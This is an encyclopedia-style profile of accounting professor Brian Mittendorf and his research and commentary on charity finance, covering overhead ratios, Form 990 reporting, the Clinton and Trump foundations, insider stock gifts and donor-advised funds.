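# Brian Mittendorf: nonprofit accounting scholar and commentator on charity finance

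## Academic career and the field of nonprofit accounting

Brian Mittendorf is a professor of accounting at Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business. He studies how financial reports affect the people who prepare and read them, and journalists often consult him on the finances of charities. *Brian Mittendorf*, the university's page about him for reporters seeking an expert, lists his fields as nonprofits, accounting and philanthropy. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a notice on Newswise, a service that connects journalists with researchers, listed him as available to comment on the charities of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

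Reporters need this kind of help because a charity has no share price and no stock analysts following it. Outsiders learn about its finances mostly from a tax form and, if the charity publishes them, audited accounts. Both follow conventions that someone used to company reports can easily misread. Mittendorf later took up the same questions in the debate over OpenAI, the AI developer that began as a nonprofit.

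### Career

According to his curriculum vitae from about 2023, Mittendorf earned a bachelor's degree in accounting at Baylor University (1992–1996) and a doctorate in accounting and management information systems at Ohio State (1998–2002). He is a certified public accountant in Ohio. He began his academic career at the Yale School of Management, as an assistant professor from 2002 and an associate professor from 2007. He returned to Ohio State as an associate professor in 2009 and became a full professor in 2013. He chaired the Department of Accounting and Management Information Systems from 2017 to 2019, then spent two years as the business college's senior associate dean for staff, human resources and culture.

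Mittendorf has held the H.P. Wolfe Chair in Accounting since 2023. Wolfe Associates, Inc. established the endowed chair in 1993, according to Ohio State University's *Max M. Fisher College of Business*. Since 2023 he has also held a courtesy professorship, an affiliation alongside his main post, at the university's John Glenn College of Public Affairs. In *Brian Mittendorf*, the college lists his expertise as nonprofit accounting, finances and governance, as well as taxes and philanthropy, and counts him among its nonprofit management faculty.

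University pages differ on his current positions. The page for reporters still lists him as Fisher Designated Professor, a title he held from 2018 to 2023, and as an editor at the *Journal of Management Accounting Research*, a role that ended in 2022. The Fisher College of Business page, *Brian Mittendorf*, lists the correct chair but also an editor's role at *Management Science*, a leading business research journal. That role has probably ended. Management Science's *Editorial Board* (2024) listed him as an associate editor for accounting in May 2024, but its *Editorial Board* (2026) did not list him in August 2026. He also edits the department at *Production and Operations Management* for papers that combine accounting and operations, and his most frequent co-author, Anil Arya, is one of the senior editors under him, according to POMS's *POM-Accounting Interface* as of December 2025.

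The most senior of these editorships is at *The Accounting Review*, the research journal of the American Accounting Association. Mittendorf became an editor there in 2023, and the association's *About the Journal* now lists him as one of four Lead Editors. According to the association's announcement of the team starting in June 2026, Lead Editors do the work of an ordinary editor and can also stand in for the journal's Senior Editor on selected manuscripts, choosing the handling editor and issuing the decision. They also help with appeals and with papers that the journal rejects without review.

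### From supply chains to charities

Mittendorf built his academic reputation on research about companies. His early papers are mainly in managerial accounting, which covers the figures a firm produces for its own decisions, such as budgets, performance measures, and the prices one division charges another. In other papers, he studies what a firm should disclose when competitors and suppliers can also read it. Most of this work is theoretical. He models a few parties who know different things and works out how each would behave under different accounting rules. The results are typically counterintuitive. For example, "The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment" (2007), written with Arya and the economist David Sappington, shows that a retailer can gain when its supplier starts selling directly to the public, because the supplier then has reason to lower its wholesale price.

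Arya was already an associate professor at Ohio State when Mittendorf arrived as a doctoral student in 1998, going by the dates in Arya's *Resume* (2023). The two have written together ever since. Arya co-wrote 55 of the 64 refereed articles on Mittendorf's curriculum vitae, including all those on charities.

Judging by his publication list, Mittendorf turned to research on charities in the mid-2010s. None of his 45 refereed articles up to 2014 has a title about nonprofits or donors. The first that does, on performance measures and careers in nonprofit organizations, came out in 2015, and one on donors' reliance on accounting followed in 2016. His biography from the National Center for the Middle Market, an Ohio State research center where he was a fellow from 2012 to 2014, describes work on supply chains, incentive contracts and competitive strategy and likewise does not mention charities.

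Mittendorf taught nonprofit finance and wrote about it for the trade press before he published papers on it in journals. He taught an MBA elective on nonprofit financial statements at Yale, which he left in 2009. By 2013 he was writing short pieces for *Exempt*, a finance magazine for nonprofit executives, and in March 2014 he published an article on the charitable tax deduction in the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*.

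Mittendorf has also kept writing about his older subjects. Nineteen of the 64 journal articles date from 2015 or later, and judging by their titles, only five of those are about charities, charitable giving or dual-purpose organizations, which pursue both profit and a social goal. The rest are still about suppliers, competitors and stock prices. His shift toward charities is much clearer in his writing for people outside universities, where charities have been the main subject since 2013.

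### Teaching and recognition

At Ohio State he teaches governmental and nonprofit accounting to undergraduates and graduate students. They learn the reporting standards, then use them to analyze the statements of selected organizations and judge their performance. He has also taught a seminar for executives of India's Tata Group on governing nongovernmental organizations and measuring their results. His honors include the EY Award for Excellence in Teaching for 2018–19 and the prize for the best paper of 2004–2006 in the *Journal of Management Accounting Research*, for a study of budgeting inside firms.

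Since 2013 Mittendorf has advised Ohio State's chapter of Students Consulting for Nonprofit Organizations, which the Illinois News Bureau describes as a national body with chapters at several universities. The students work free of charge for organizations around Columbus. In Ohio State's *G.O.A.L.S*, one student recalls leading a team that helped the German Village Society with a plan to repair sidewalks.

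The *NonProfit Times*, a trade paper, put Mittendorf on its annual "Power and Influence Top 50" in each year from 2019 to 2022. The editors observed in *NPT Power & Influence Top 50 (2019)* that his roughly 1,900 Twitter followers were a small audience but included regulators and nonprofit finance officials. *NPT Power & Influence Top 50 (2021)* described him going through the tax filings of the National Rifle Association and the Gates Foundation line by line. The paper's staff, its contributors and a few executives choose the fifty from about 300 candidates, looking for an effect on the sector in the preceding twelve months. The listing is therefore decent evidence that people who run charities pay attention to Mittendorf, but it has little bearing on the quality of his research, which the selectors did not set out to judge.

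### How a charity reports its finances

A charity has no owners. An organization can hold charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code only if none of its earnings benefit insiders, a rule economists call the nondistribution constraint. A charity may run a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it cannot pay dividends. When it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. Its directors control the organization but have no stake they could sell. In place of shareholders' equity, its balance sheet reports "net assets", which belong to the organization itself.

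Nonprofit accounts have different readers from company accounts, and they are read for different reasons. Shareholders read a company's report to value what they own, and can sell their shares or vote against the board if they dislike it. Donors have already given their money and often never meet the people it was meant to help, so they cannot easily tell how good the service was. Grant-making foundations, lenders, charity-rating services, reporters, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the state attorneys general who police charitable assets also read the accounts. Some of these readers can insist on more information, but ordinary donors must rely on what the law or the charity provides.

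Most tax-exempt organizations file Form 990, an information return, with the IRS every year, and anyone may read it. Churches are exempt, and very small organizations file a shorter version. Unlike a company's accounts, the form includes what the charity says its programs achieved, the pay of its officers and best-paid employees, its governance policies, and its dealings with insiders. It covers one legal entity at a time, so a charity with several affiliates may appear in several returns. It also arrives late. A charity whose year ended in December 2025 had until mid-May 2026 to file, or until mid-November with an extension.

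Charities must also give the IRS the names of their substantial contributors. The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, sued, arguing that this requirement violates the First Amendment. Brunson (2026) reports in *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure* that the trial court declined to rule for either side without weighing the credibility of witnesses, and that in November 2026 a majority of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed it and upheld the requirement. The case concerns disclosure to the government. The public copy of Form 990 can omit donors' names unless the filer is a private foundation.

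A charity's audited financial statements follow the Financial Accounting Standards Board's standards for nonprofits, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on them. They usually combine the charity with the affiliates it controls. They also separate net assets with donor restrictions from those without, which matters because a university with a large endowment can still have trouble paying an unexpected bill. The notes cover pledges, debts and how much cash the charity could raise within a year. No general federal rule requires charities to have an audit or publish one, but many states, lenders and large funders require an audit.

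Audited statements and Form 990 can give different results for the same year. Audited statements count a rise in the value of investments the charity still holds, and some donated professional services, as additions to its resources. Form 990 leaves both out of revenue and reconciles the difference elsewhere. When the stock market rises, the audited statements may therefore show a surplus while Form 990 shows a deficit. In both documents, a charity that receives a firm promise of $3 million over three years records nearly all of it in the first year, and may then seem to lose money in the next two even if its finances are going as planned.

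**Functional expenses.** Both documents sort a charity's costs by purpose into programs, management and fundraising. Some costs fall plainly into one category. Others serve several at once, and the charity has to divide them by some reasonable method, such as records of staff time or the floor space each activity takes up. Take an invented charity that spends $1 million in a year:

| Cost | Programs | Management | Fundraising | Total |
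|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $520,000 | $97,500 | $32,500 | $650,000 |
| Rent | $120,000 | $22,500 | $7,500 | $150,000 |
| Mailing | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $740,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 | $1,000,000 |

Management and fundraising together cost $260,000, so the overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to those two functions, is 26 percent. Classifying the cost of the mailing takes the most judgment. Suppose the mailing both teaches readers to recognize a disease and asks them for money. Accounting standards let the charity assign part of the cost to programs only if the mailing's purpose, audience and content meet set conditions. Otherwise, the whole $200,000 counts as fundraising and the ratio rises to 36 percent, even though the spending is the same. Staff time is also hard to divide, since an executive director may talk to a donor and plan a program in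 the same afternoon.

US law presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify by type. Many other organizations qualify by showing broad support, and the usual test requires about a third of their support over five years to come from the public or from government. An ordinary donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total. If a charity raises $10 million over the period, $9 million of it from one family and the rest in small gifts, its public support is $1.2 million, or 12 percent, which is far below a third. The charity would have to rely on other facts to qualify.

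A private foundation usually gets its money from one source and must generally distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. It pays a tax on investment income, faces strict rules against dealings with insiders, and files a separate return, Form 990-PF, that lists its donors and each of its grants. A public charity has no minimum annual payout, and its donors can deduct gifts up to a larger share of their income.

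A PolitiFact article from October 2016, carried by the speaker directory ExpertFile, quotes Mittendorf explaining that the Clinton Foundation is a public charity despite its name. The Donald J. Trump Foundation, by contrast, was a private foundation. PolitiFact rated false a claim by Mike Pence, then the Republican candidate for vice president, that the Clinton Foundation did little charitable work. Grants to other groups were a small part of its budget, as one would expect of a charity that runs most of its programs with its own staff. The cost of those programs appears in the functional expenses, under salaries, travel and supplies.

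## Research on how accounting affects charities and donors

Donors and charity-rating services act on a charity's published functional expenses. Its managers know this when they decide what to spend, so the accounts can change what the charity does. In most of his academic work on charities and giving, Mittendorf studies such effects with small mathematical models, the method he had already used to study suppliers and retailers.

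### How the models work

The researcher first sets out what each party wants and knows. A manager might know how well a program runs, for instance, while donors see only the tax return. The researcher then finds an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Next, the researcher changes the accounting rule, perhaps by letting donors see costs sorted by function, and solves the model again. Because nothing else has changed, any difference between the two solutions must come from the rule change.

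A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is most useful against sweeping claims. If charity leaders say that publishing overhead figures can only do harm, one coherent model in which the figures do some good shows that their argument is incomplete. But researchers need data to learn how often an effect occurs among real charities and how large it is.

### Executives and their reputations

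Many people work hard partly because outsiders' opinions of them affect their future pay. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and Arya and Mittendorf studied it in groups and teams in *The Benefits of Aggregate Performance Metrics in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2011).

In the simplest version, developed by the economist Bengt Holmström, a manager's measured performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Outsiders see only the total, so they subtract the effort they expect and treat part of the remainder as a sign of talent. If talent and luck vary equally among managers, an extra $1,000 of measured performance adds $500 to the outsiders' estimate of what the manager's talent contributes. The manager therefore has a reason to work even without a bonus. Because outsiders already expect this effort, it does not inflate their estimate of the manager's talent, but a manager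 who stopped working as hard would look less talented.

Arya and Mittendorf (2015), in *Career concerns and accounting performance measures in nonprofit organizations*, apply this idea to executives who care how outsiders see them. They respond to a common complaint in the sector that accounting measures are imperfect, often biased, and push charities to spend too little on fundraising and administration. In their model, publishing functional expenses can reduce an executive's incentive to overspend on fundraising and can move money back into programs, but it can also undermine investment in long-term infrastructure.

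An executive's concern for reputation can explain both effects. Raising a lot of money looks impressive, so an executive may keep fundraising after it stops helping the mission. This is less tempting when the fundraising costs are public. But a new computer system also adds to reported overhead, and its benefits may come only after the executive has left.

The result does not fully support either side of the overhead debate. Whether disclosure helps on balance depends on which problem is worse at a given charity, and that could well differ between a charity that relies on paid telemarketers and one that cannot afford a bookkeeper.

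### Donors and chains of charities

Donations often pass through more than one organization before reaching people in need. In *Donor Reliance on Accounting and its Consequences for the Charitable Distribution Channel*, Arya and Mittendorf (2016) study how charities organize these chains when donors rely on accounting measures of efficiency. In this setting, donors get the measures from the charity or a rating service, and the measures influence how much they give later. A charity deciding how to deliver aid must therefore consider its future donations as well as the people it serves.

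In a hypothetical case, a national charity receives $1 million, spends $100,000 on its own overhead and grants the remaining $900,000 to a local charity, which spends a fifth of the grant, $180,000, on overhead. The national charity counts the whole grant as program spending, so it reports an overhead ratio of 10 percent, although $280,000 went to overhead in total. If it had run the same program itself at the same cost, it would have reported 28 percent. A donor comparing overhead ratios would prefer the grant arrangement, even though the beneficiaries receive the same amount either way.

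### Companies with a social goal

*Beyond Profits* (Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan, 2019) models dual-purpose organizations as firms that value both their profits and the benefit their customers receive. Public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI's business, are one type of dual-purpose organization. They are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' interests.

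Arya and colleagues study what firms that pursue both profit and a social goal, and their competitors, choose to disclose. A company often knows something about its market that its rivals do not, such as how strong demand is, and disclosing it may lead them to expand or hold back. The researchers find that having a social goal, or competing against a firm that has one, changes a firm's incentives to disclose. A purely profit-seeking company may therefore report differently once a dual-purpose rival enters its industry.

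They also work out when a dual-purpose firm can survive commercially and what mix of firms an industry ends up with. They conclude that competition itself can produce industries in which some firms pursue more than profit, even though a firm that cares about its customers gives up some chances to charge them more. A textbook example, simpler than their model and with invented numbers, shows how. Firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell, and each firm chooses how much to sell. In the second case, A bases its choice on its own profit plus a third of all customers' gains, and B knows this.

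| | Both firms seek only profit | A also values customers' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Units A sells | 4 | 6 |
| Units B sells | 4 | 3 |
| Price | $4 | $3 |
| A's profit | $16 | $18 |
| B's profit | $16 | $9 |

A's profit rises because B expects A to sell a lot and cuts back. This result depends on how the firms are assumed to compete. If they sold slightly different products and competed by setting prices, A's low price would normally lead B to lower its own, and A would earn less than before.

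The social goal in *Beyond Profits* is also fairly narrow, since it concerns a firm's customers. A company that promises to benefit people who never buy from it would need a different model.

### Gifts of stock by company insiders

In the last weeks of 2021, Elon Musk made headlines by selling $16.4 billion of Tesla stock. He was also giving away more than $5.7 billion of the stock, but the public learned this only months later. Arya, Mittendorf and Ramanan used the case in a July 2022 commentary for the *NonProfit Times* to explain a gap in US securities rules. Company insiders had to report a sale on Form 4 within two business days, but they could wait to report a gift on Form 5, an annual filing.

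The gap mattered because people who donate stock can generally deduct the market price of the shares and also avoid tax on any increase in their value. Insiders who know bad news is coming can therefore claim a larger deduction by giving before the price falls. Earlier research on actual gifts found that insiders' donations tend to follow price rises and precede price drops.

In *Tax-Favored Stock Donations by Corporate Insiders and Consequences for Equity Markets* (2022), the same three researchers model a stock market with ordinary traders and with insiders who may donate shares. Some insiders know things about the company that the market does not. Insiders weigh the tax saving and the satisfaction of giving against the value to them of keeping the shares. The researchers find that gifts, like sales, can reflect inside information. But compared with informed trading, gifts leave the market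 more liquid, meaning investors can trade more easily without moving the price. Gifts also keep prices closer to what the company is worth and protect other investors better.

The main reason is that a seller receives the whole price, while a donor benefits only through the tax deduction. Suppose, ignoring capital gains tax, that a share trades at $100, an insider knows it is worth $60, and the insider's tax rate is 40 percent. Selling the share brings in $100, which is $40 more than it is worth, but donating it saves only $40 in tax, which is $20 less than it is worth. An insider interested only in money would sell this share, but would donate it rather than keep it only if it were worth less than $40.

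Many public charities sell donated shares quickly, and a large sale pushes the price down. The donor's deduction depends on the market price, so this also makes an oversized gift less attractive.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had meanwhile proposed that insiders report gifts as quickly as sales. The three researchers responded on March 9, 2022 with a comment letter, *File No. S7-20-21, Rule 10b5-1 and Insider Trading*, in which they raised two points. They did not oppose faster reporting outright, and in their later commentary they wrote that it might be warranted to curb exploitation.

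The three wrote in their letter that the type of recipient matters. A donor to a private foundation typically controls when the foundation sells the shares, so the price pressure that restrains gifts to public charities is missing. The letter cites a 2009 study by David Yermack, who found that chief executives timed gifts to private foundations more strategically. The three asked whether the SEC should treat gifts to these foundations differently. They suggested that donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities from which donors recommend grants, might need the same treatment if donors could control the sale.

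They also argued that treating gifts and trades alike might lead some insiders to trade instead of give. If so, the rule could make markets work less well and leave charities with less money.

The SEC adopted the gift provision as proposed. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), requires officers, directors and holders of more than 10 percent of a company's stock to report gifts of its shares within two business days. The old deadline allowed a delay of up to 410 days. The requirement applies to reports filed from April 1, 2023. The SEC made no distinction between foundations and public charities, and it declined another commenter's suggestion to cover only gifts to charities affiliated with the insider, because the problems it had identified could arise with any recipient.

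The SEC cited the letter as evidence that gifts can reflect inside information. It also acknowledged the finding that gifts harm markets less than trades do, but cautioned that this came from a theoretical model, not data on actual gifts. In the SEC's view, a gift that the charity soon sells is in effect a sale followed by a cash gift, so well-timed gifts come at other investors' expense.

The SEC's argument is stronger. The model compares an informed gift with an informed sale, but selling on inside information is already illegal. An insider who decides against a well-timed gift may keep the shares, in which case the rule protects other investors without causing extra trading. The coauthors' worry still applies to insiders who would trade anyway and expect not to be caught, though their number can't be determined from the letter or the model. The effect in either direction is probably small,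 since the SEC estimated that about 3,000 insiders already reported gifts on Form 4 in 2021, while about 800 used Form 5, including about 200 who used both.

### Overhead and the 100 percent promise

A charity can cut its overhead ratio without changing anything it does. For example, a hypothetical food bank spends $1 million a year, including $200,000 on a building that holds its warehouse and offices. It first records the whole building cost as management. After measuring the floor space and finding that the warehouse takes up three-quarters of it, the food bank reclassifies $150,000 as program spending.

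| | Building counted as management | Building divided by floor space |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | $700,000 | $850,000 |
| Management | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Fundraising | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Overhead ratio | 30 percent | 15 percent |

The food bank gives the same food to the same people in both columns. The new method is more accurate here, but a manager could get the same improvement dishonestly by exaggerating the size of the warehouse. Many managers do inflate the share of spending they report as going to programs, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020), an article about research by Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang. *Do Donors Discount Low-Quality Accounting Information?* found that the average donor discounts an inflated ratio only when the charity used the simplest and most visible methods, and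 that donors began doing so only after 1998, when financial data on charities had become easier to get.

Mittendorf's own criticism of the ratio would apply even if every charity classified its costs perfectly. In *Is the 100 Percent Promise Right for Your Nonprofit?* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, July 2022), he argues that the ratio describes the average dollar a charity spends, while donors should care about what happens to the next one. He borrows the point from managerial accounting, where a manufacturer deciding whether to make one more unit should look at the added cost of that unit, not its share of the factory's total costs.

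Suppose a charity spends $200,000 on administration regardless of its size. If it spends $800,000 on programs, its overhead ratio is 20 percent. If it grows and spends $1.8 million on programs, the ratio falls to 10 percent. An extra dollar goes entirely to programs in both cases, so the lower ratio reflects only the charity's larger size. Mittendorf warns of a possible cycle in which donors who prefer low ratios give more to large charities, which then report even lower ratios.

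This is why he sees some merit in the "100 percent promise", a pledge that every new donation will go to programs. A charity that makes this pledge must find someone else to pay for administration. Robin Hood, which fights poverty in New York City, relies on its board members, and Pelotonia, which raises money for cancer research at Mittendorf's university, relies on corporate partners. Mittendorf cites research that found the promise increases donations more than matching offers do.

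Vu Le, founder of the website NonprofitAF, has called the model "nonsensical, manipulative, and insulting" to people whose work counts as overhead, and argues that it makes fundraising harder for charities with high overhead. Mittendorf shares part of this concern. He writes that donors often take the promise to mean that a charity has no overhead, and that charities should not present it as a sign of superior virtue.

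He also thinks the promise may suit only a few charities. It works best for those that have predictable, mostly fixed administrative costs and can easily track their program costs and expand their programs. A charity that makes grants to a single research institute fits well. Smile Train, which funds cleft surgery, had trouble with its promise because it spent money in several ways and donors could not tell which ones the promise covered. Even card fees can cause difficulty, since a surge in donations brings processing costs that the charity has promised not to pay out of those donations.

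Another objection is that a charity can keep its promise to spend public donations only on programs and still have high overhead. If board members give $200,000 for administration and the public gives $800,000 for programs, 20 percent of the budget still goes to overhead. If the board members would have been willing to pay for programs instead, the promise changes only whose money pays for what. It does more good if it attracts donors who would not otherwise have given, as the research Mittendorf cites suggests it can.

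Mittendorf returned to the subject in the same magazine with "Moving Beyond Overhead", a two-page article in its Fall 2023 issue.

Mittendorf had earlier warned charities against dismissing donors' interest in overhead. In June 2013 three charity evaluators, the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, Charity Navigator and GuideStar, published a letter urging donors to pay less attention to overhead. That November, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Overhead Debate* (2013), he argued that the message was badly timed. Journalists had just reported on charities that spent very little of their donations on their missions, and on embezzlement and other irregularities at more than 1,000 nonprofits. He granted that the letter still treated extreme overhead as a possible sign of fraud or mismanagement, but said charities accused of misconduct had begun to cite the letter in their defense.

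His remedy was to give donors more information. Charities could show what they spend on salaries, advertising, postage and consultants, which he thought would cost little because accounting standards already required them to compile the figures. He also wanted outside reviewers to check charities' internal controls routinely. The spending disclosures fit with his later criticism of the ratio, since a donor with those details could see why a charity's overhead is high.

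Many critics would rather judge charities by their results. *When Dollars Don't Tell the Whole Story* (Harris, Neely and Parsons, 2026) points out that donors and regulators already encourage charities to publish figures on their mission activities. *Want Charities to Be Evaluated Based on Impact?*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, gives three reasons not to rely on such figures alone. Auditors can trace spending more easily than they can verify how many people learned to read. Donors can compare the spending of a literacy group and a homeless shelter, but not their results. Managers control their budgets far more than their outcomes, so judging them by outcomes gives them a reason to avoid the hardest cases. The article recommends judging charities by both spending and results.

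The ratio is most useful as a check on waste when it stays extreme. A difference between 15 and 30 percent may only reflect how a charity divides the cost of a building. If an established charity spends 80 percent of its budget on telemarketers year after year, neither its size nor its accounting method is likely to explain it, and a donor has good reason to ask why before giving.

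## Public positions on charity disclosure and donor-advised funds

By the 2016 presidential campaign, Mittendorf was writing a blog about charity finances, "Counting on Charity", according to Newswise. He also wrote for the trade press and for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to general readers. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he described Burning Man, the desert festival, as an unlikely leader in financial transparency. He supported proposed accounting rules for nonprofits because he expected them to help readers at little cost to charities.

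### The Clinton and Trump foundations

Several Republicans claimed during the campaign that the Clinton Foundation spent very little on charity. A group supporting Carly Fiorina, a candidate for the nomination, put the share at about 6 percent of revenue. The party's chairman, Reince Priebus, claimed the foundation had "about 80 percent overhead". FactCheck.org explained in *Where Does Clinton Foundation Money Go?* (2015) that Fiorina had counted only grants to other charities and ignored the programs the foundation ran itself. PolitiFact rated Priebus's claim false and traced it to the same confusion.

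In *How to Understand the Clinton Foundation*, published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy in June 2015, Mittendorf wrote that grants are a reasonable first measure of a grantmaker's work, but not of the work of an operating charity, which runs its own programs.

In a September 2016 article for The Conversation, Mittendorf explained that the Clintons had two different kinds of foundation. The Clinton Family Foundation, a private foundation, received $10.2 million from the couple from 2010 to 2014 and gave $9.8 million to charities. The much larger Clinton Foundation raised $807 million in the same years, only 0.4 percent of it from the family, and ran its own programs. The names are easy to confuse, and Nonprofit Quarterly criticized the Wall Street Journal for confusing them.

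In 2014 the Clinton Foundation and its affiliates spent $250 million, 87.2 percent of it on programs. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which secures cheaper medicines for poorer countries, accounted for $143 million. Pay made up 37 percent of all program spending, meetings 12 percent and travel 8 percent.

The Donald J. Trump Foundation, a grantmaker, spent $597,000 in its most recent year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted 48 gifts in one year, the largest being $100,000 to the charitable arm of Citizens United, a conservative advocacy group. The share of spending that goes out as grants is useless for comparing this foundation with the Clinton Foundation, because it would probably have made the Trump Foundation look far more charitable.

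The Federalist (2015), a conservative magazine, calculated that grants took less than 10 percent of the Clinton Foundation's budget from 2011 to 2013. The magazine also called the foundation's claim to spend 88 percent on programs "demonstrably false", because its tax forms showed 80 percent. Mittendorf replied that the two figures described different things. Form 990 covered the parent charity alone, while the audited statements also included the health affiliate. Invented numbers show how both can be right:

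| | Total spending | Spending on programs | Program share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent charity | $100 million | $80 million | 80 percent |
| Health affiliate | $200 million | $184 million | 92 percent |
| Combined | $300 million | $264 million | 88 percent |

The Federalist also reported that the foundation had almost stopped distributing medicines by 2011. The magazine had compared combined figures for 2008 and 2009 with the parent's tax forms for later years, which left out the affiliate that supplied most of the medicines. Mittendorf found that the combined figures fell, but by less than the magazine alleged.

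Correcting these figures did not answer the complaints about influence. Fortune (2016) described a review in which lawyers found a board made up mostly of insiders, weak oversight, and a loose approach to conflict-of-interest rules. A charity can spend 87 percent of its budget on programs and still have those problems. Mittendorf acknowledged that some donors had an interest in State Department business, and that financial statements could not show whether the foundation had made the best use of its money. He had also compared the foundation with the Carter Center, the charity founded by former president Jimmy Carter, and the foundation's rising payroll costs stood out.

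### A gift to a donor-advised fund

Mittendorf begins his accounting course by asking students to name the ten US charities that raise the most money. They mention the Red Cross and United Way, but nobody has ever named Fidelity Charitable, he told Vox in a 2019 interview noted by the Fisher College of Business. In a 2017 article excerpted by ExpertFile, he pointed out that Fidelity Charitable had topped the Chronicle of Philanthropy's list for 2015. Fidelity Charitable, an affiliate of the investment company Fidelity, is the largest of the charities that run donor-advised funds (DAFs), known as DAF sponsors.

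Suppose a donor with an income of $1 million owns shares bought years ago for $10,000 and now worth $100,000. The donor gives them to a DAF sponsor in December 2026. The sponsor becomes the legal owner, and the donor can take the deduction that year. Greenberg (2026), in *Charitable giving shifts to targeted gifts as new tax rules bite*, reports that new rules exclude gifts up to 0.5 percent of income from the deduction and cap the tax saving at 35 percent of the amount deducted. The first $5,000 of this gift therefore earns no deduction, and the other $95,000 saves the donor up to $33,250. By giving the shares away instead of selling them, the donor also avoids $18,000 in tax on the $90,000 gain, assuming a 20 percent rate.

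The sponsor sells the shares and invests the proceeds, usually as the donor recommends. Three years later, the donor recommends a $20,000 grant to a food bank. The sponsor checks that the food bank is eligible and sends the money. The remaining $80,000, plus any growth, can stay in the account indefinitely.

A donor to a private foundation could have taken the same deduction for publicly traded shares, within lower limits. But if the shares were in a private company, the donor could generally deduct only their $10,000 cost. Mittendorf considers this difference a major reason for the growth of donor-advised funds at sponsors affiliated with investment companies, which specialize in accepting such assets.

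The sponsor's Form 990 would tell an outsider little about this gift:

| Public on the sponsor's Form 990 | Not public |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts and their combined value | Balance and age of each account |
| Total paid into and out of all accounts | Which accounts made no grants |
| Charities that received more than $5,000, with amounts | Which account or donor each grant came from |

The sponsor would include the $20,000 in the total it reports sending to the food bank. Even the food bank might not know who recommended the grant. The public part of the form can also contain mistakes. After Fidelity Charitable funded a group that supported Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, Mittendorf said Fidelity Charitable appeared to have filled out its forms incorrectly by reporting no recipients outside section 501(c)(3), according to the Washington Examiner's *Major charity raises legal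 questions by funding pro-Harris dark money operation*.

### Fairbairn v. Fidelity

The sponsor of a donor-advised fund legally owns the money, but donors often treat it as theirs. Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, former hedge fund managers, gave Fidelity Charitable 1.93 million shares of Energous, a small technology company, at the end of 2017. Fidelity Charitable sold them all on the last trading day of the year. The couple sued, alleging that Fidelity Charitable had broken promises about the sale and pushed the price down, reducing both their deduction and the money available for charity.

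Mittendorf (2019), in *Fairbairn vs. Fidelity*, used the allegations to explain four concerns about commercial sponsors:

- They compete for donors by handling complicated assets, when the public might expect charities to compete on how well they use gifts.
- They let donors deduct the full value of assets that would be hard to sell at that price.
- They may let donors keep control of gifts that are supposed to be irrevocable. The Fairbairns had wanted a say in when the shares were sold as well as in where the money went.
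- They may serve their corporate affiliates, which earn fees on money that stays invested. The lawsuit suggested that Fidelity Charitable had sold quickly to help Fidelity Investments meet a year-end target for assets under management.

Mittendorf hoped the case would produce evidence on the last two points. In February 2021, after a trial without a jury, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled for Fidelity Charitable on every claim. In her opinion, reproduced in GiftLaw Pro's *Fairbairn*, she found that the couple had proved only one of the alleged promises, that sales would not exceed 10 percent of the day's trading. Fidelity Charitable had kept that promise, with sales of about 6.7 percent. The shares sold for about $44 million, and the couple received a $52 million deduction. Corley accepted that the selling had probably lowered the price, but found no proof that Fidelity Charitable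 had been careless by the standards of a DAF sponsor. Its published policy was to sell donated stock as soon as possible.

The ruling weakens the case for the fourth concern, because that policy explains the quick sale without a year-end target. Corley made no finding about such a target. On control, Corley stressed that Fidelity Charitable owned the shares when it sold them, and rejected an expert's opinion partly because he had assumed the Fairbairns still owned them. But according to the lawyer Richard Fox, an earlier ruling in the case held that a sponsor's legal control did not defeat a claim of false promises. The National Association of Estate Planners and Councils notes that neither Fairbairn nor similar cases decided whether donors can enforce their advisory privileges.

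### Research with Helen Flannery

Mittendorf and Helen Flannery, a researcher at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, have used Form 990 data to study what goes into DAFs and where it ends up. They first compared the gifts that DAF sponsors and other charities received from 2020 to 2022. Mittendorf wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor-Advised Funds Are Drawing a Lot of Assets Besides Cash* (2024) that noncash gifts made up more than 16 percent of the average sponsor's revenue but about 3 percent of giving to charities overall. At the largest national sponsors, the average was 46 percent. Investments made up more than 90 percent of the average sponsor's noncash gifts, compared with about 33 percent at a conventional charity. The full study appeared in 2025 as a chapter in *Nonprofit Operations and Supply Chain Management*.

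Mittendorf is concerned that gifts of appreciated property cost the government more tax revenue than cash gifts do. Lund and Adams (2025), writing for the brokerage firm Schwab in *Noncash Charitable Contributions for Tax-Smart Giving*, argue that these gifts can help both donor and charity. The charity can receive the property's full value, whereas a donor who sold it first would have less to give after tax. This is a real benefit, but the charity may wait years for it if the gift goes through a donor-advised fund.

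Another paper, *Charitable Objectives or Donor Benefits?* (2025), measures whether sponsors' websites emphasize charitable goals or benefits to donors. Among national sponsors, those that stressed donor benefits held more DAF assets, mainly because they paid out a smaller share rather than because they received more. Donors who want to hold on to their money may choose sponsors that advertise to them, so the wording does not necessarily cause the lower payout.

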